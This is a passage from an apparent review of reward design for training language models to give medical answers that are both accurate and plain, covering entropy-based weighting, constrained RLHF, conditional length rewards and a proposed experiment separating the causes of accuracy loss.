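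w_k = exp(−H_k/2) / (sum of exp(−H/2) over all rules)

where H is the entropy. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five values has an entropy of 1.61. One that gives the same rating 90% of the time and another rating 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.33, and gets about 1.9 times as much weight. On a test of whether reward models prefer safe answers, these weights scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with them.

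The formula gives the largest weight to a rule that rates every answer the same, because that rule has zero entropy, even though it can't distinguish any answers. A criterion can also be important but hard to grade reliably. Drug interactions may be hard for a judge to grade, but lowering their weight for that reason would reduce the penalty for ignoring dangerous ones. Giving the judge better evidence would be safer.

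### Limits and conditions

Fixed weights keep rewarding a quality even after more of it stops being useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead set a target for each reward at the point where raising it further no longer improves the answers. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue conversations, and looked for these points by comparing two rewards with a separate evaluation score.

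In their most successful method, the weight on a reward rises while its average is below the target and falls once the average is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. The model stays as close to its starting version as the targets allow. This method beat fixed weights and held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so a designer has to find the right targets fairly precisely.

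The best targets for the two rewards together differed from the best targets for each reward alone, because the rewards were correlated. Finding the combined targets also required some access to a trusted score. Moskovitz and colleagues used a set of automatic metrics as that score, but someone designing a reward for health answers would need ratings from physicians and patients.

Targets of this kind suit clarity better than accuracy because they apply to averages. An average accuracy of 0.95 could mean 19 perfect answers and one that is completely wrong, so accuracy needs a standard that applies to each answer.

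Liu and colleagues tested such a standard on mathematics problems. They rewarded models for correct solutions and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying short was easier, so the models learned it first and initially became less accurate. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct solutions. These are the results on AIME problems for a model with 7 billion parameters, trained with separate advantages.

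| Length reward | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short solution | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for short, correct solutions | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition allowed more long solutions but made the model more accurate than it had been before training.

A designer could likewise add clarity to the reward only when accuracy is at least 0.95. A would get 0.97 + 0.45 = 1.42, C 0.80 and B 0.60. Unlike a strict minimum, this rule still ranks C above B, so the model can learn to be more accurate even when no answer reaches 0.95. That makes it a better starting point for medicine than a plain average.

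However, a medical accuracy score usually comes from a fallible judge. If the judge mistakenly gave B an accuracy of 0.95, B would get 1.95, the highest reward. The condition therefore makes the judge's errors more harmful, especially near the threshold.

### Do accuracy and plainness conflict?

The rule for combining accuracy and clarity would matter much less if a model could always write more plainly without losing accuracy. The models that Qiu and colleagues trained to write plainly often lost accuracy, but their reward had no term for accuracy. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) also leaves accuracy out of its reward, which depends on length, varied vocabulary and punctuation. It relies entirely on earlier training to keep the explanations correct. Losses under such rewards are weak evidence that plain language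 itself makes models less accurate.

Qiu and colleagues' comparison of models without this training supports that view. They asked each model to write at a grade 6 level without jargon. Across four types of question, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged between grades 3.1 and 4.7, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 7.7 and 9.4. Yet their accuracy differed by no more than about two percentage points on any type, though the test measured only whether answers contained enough information for multiple-choice questions.

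Training models on plain-language texts written by experts may also help. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026) reports that with prompts alone, most models oversimplified medical texts, possibly losing detail. After this training, the reading levels of their outputs became more consistent.

Another option is to handle accuracy and clarity in separate steps. The system in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* takes information about diabetes from trusted sources, then rewrites its answer until a program confirms the reading grade. It reached the sixth-grade target for at least 96.7% of questions in every test condition. But reaching the target doesn't show that the rewriting kept every qualification.

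The opposing argument is that some content can't be shortened without losing something a patient needs. The warning "Don't take this if you are pregnant" is no use without the condition. In the cholesterol answer that Qiu and colleagues discuss, the trained model named statins but merged several other drug classes, including fibrates and bile-acid sequestrants, into one vague sentence. A patient who can't tolerate statins needs to know that these alternatives exist and differ.

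*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) provides some evidence that accuracy and clarity conflict. Instructions that kept health summaries faithful to patients' records also substantially raised the summaries' reading grade. The paper cautions that readability formulas may overstate some of the loss in clarity. The summaries mentioned more medical terms in total but fewer per word, so they must have become longer.

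Length may explain much of the disagreement. Consider two ways of describing the benefit of a statin, with invented figures:

- "Statins lower your risk of a heart attack."
- "Out of 100 people like you, about 10 will have a heart attack in the next 10 years. If all 100 took a statin, about 7 would."

Only the longer version helps the patient decide whether the benefit is worth a daily tablet. Adding the probabilities increases the length from 8 words to 27 but barely changes the reading grade (FKGL), which goes from 3.8 to 3.7 if each number counts as one syllable. Guidroz and colleagues' trial also suggests that texts can keep technical terms, explain them and still be easier to understand.

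Accuracy therefore seems to conflict more with brevity than with plain words. But brevity can be part of clarity, because a patient who stops reading after three sentences won't see a warning in the tenth, however plainly the model writes it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether the losses come from the reward or from the content, a designer could train copies of one model on the same health questions with three different rewards:

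1. plainness alone;
2. plainness and a general accuracy score;
3. plainness and a checklist of the qualifiers, drug classes and probabilities that each answer needs.

Each reward would need to be tested with several weights and several length limits, such as 60 words, 150 words and no limit. Physicians would grade each answer's accuracy without knowing which reward had produced it, and patients would take comprehension tests. The designer should compare models whose answers patients understand equally well, because a model that simplifies less will usually lose less accuracy.

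If the general accuracy score or the checklist prevents the loss at every length, the original reward caused it. If the loss remains only under the tightest limit, the cause is the lack of space. If it remains even in long answers, either the content is hard to put in plain language or the model hasn't learned to do so. Medical writers could help determine which by answering the same questions under the same limits. If their answers are both accurate and clear, the content can be expressed plainly.

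Earlier experiments don't show how best to combine accuracy and clarity in one reward. Nasimov and colleagues compared their system with and without reinforcement learning, but didn't test removing only the factual term. Wu and colleagues removed a factual reward and saw accuracy fall, but they weren't training a model to write plainly or about medicine. The results may also depend on the content, since a drug name takes one word, but explaining a probability so that patients understand it may take two sentences.
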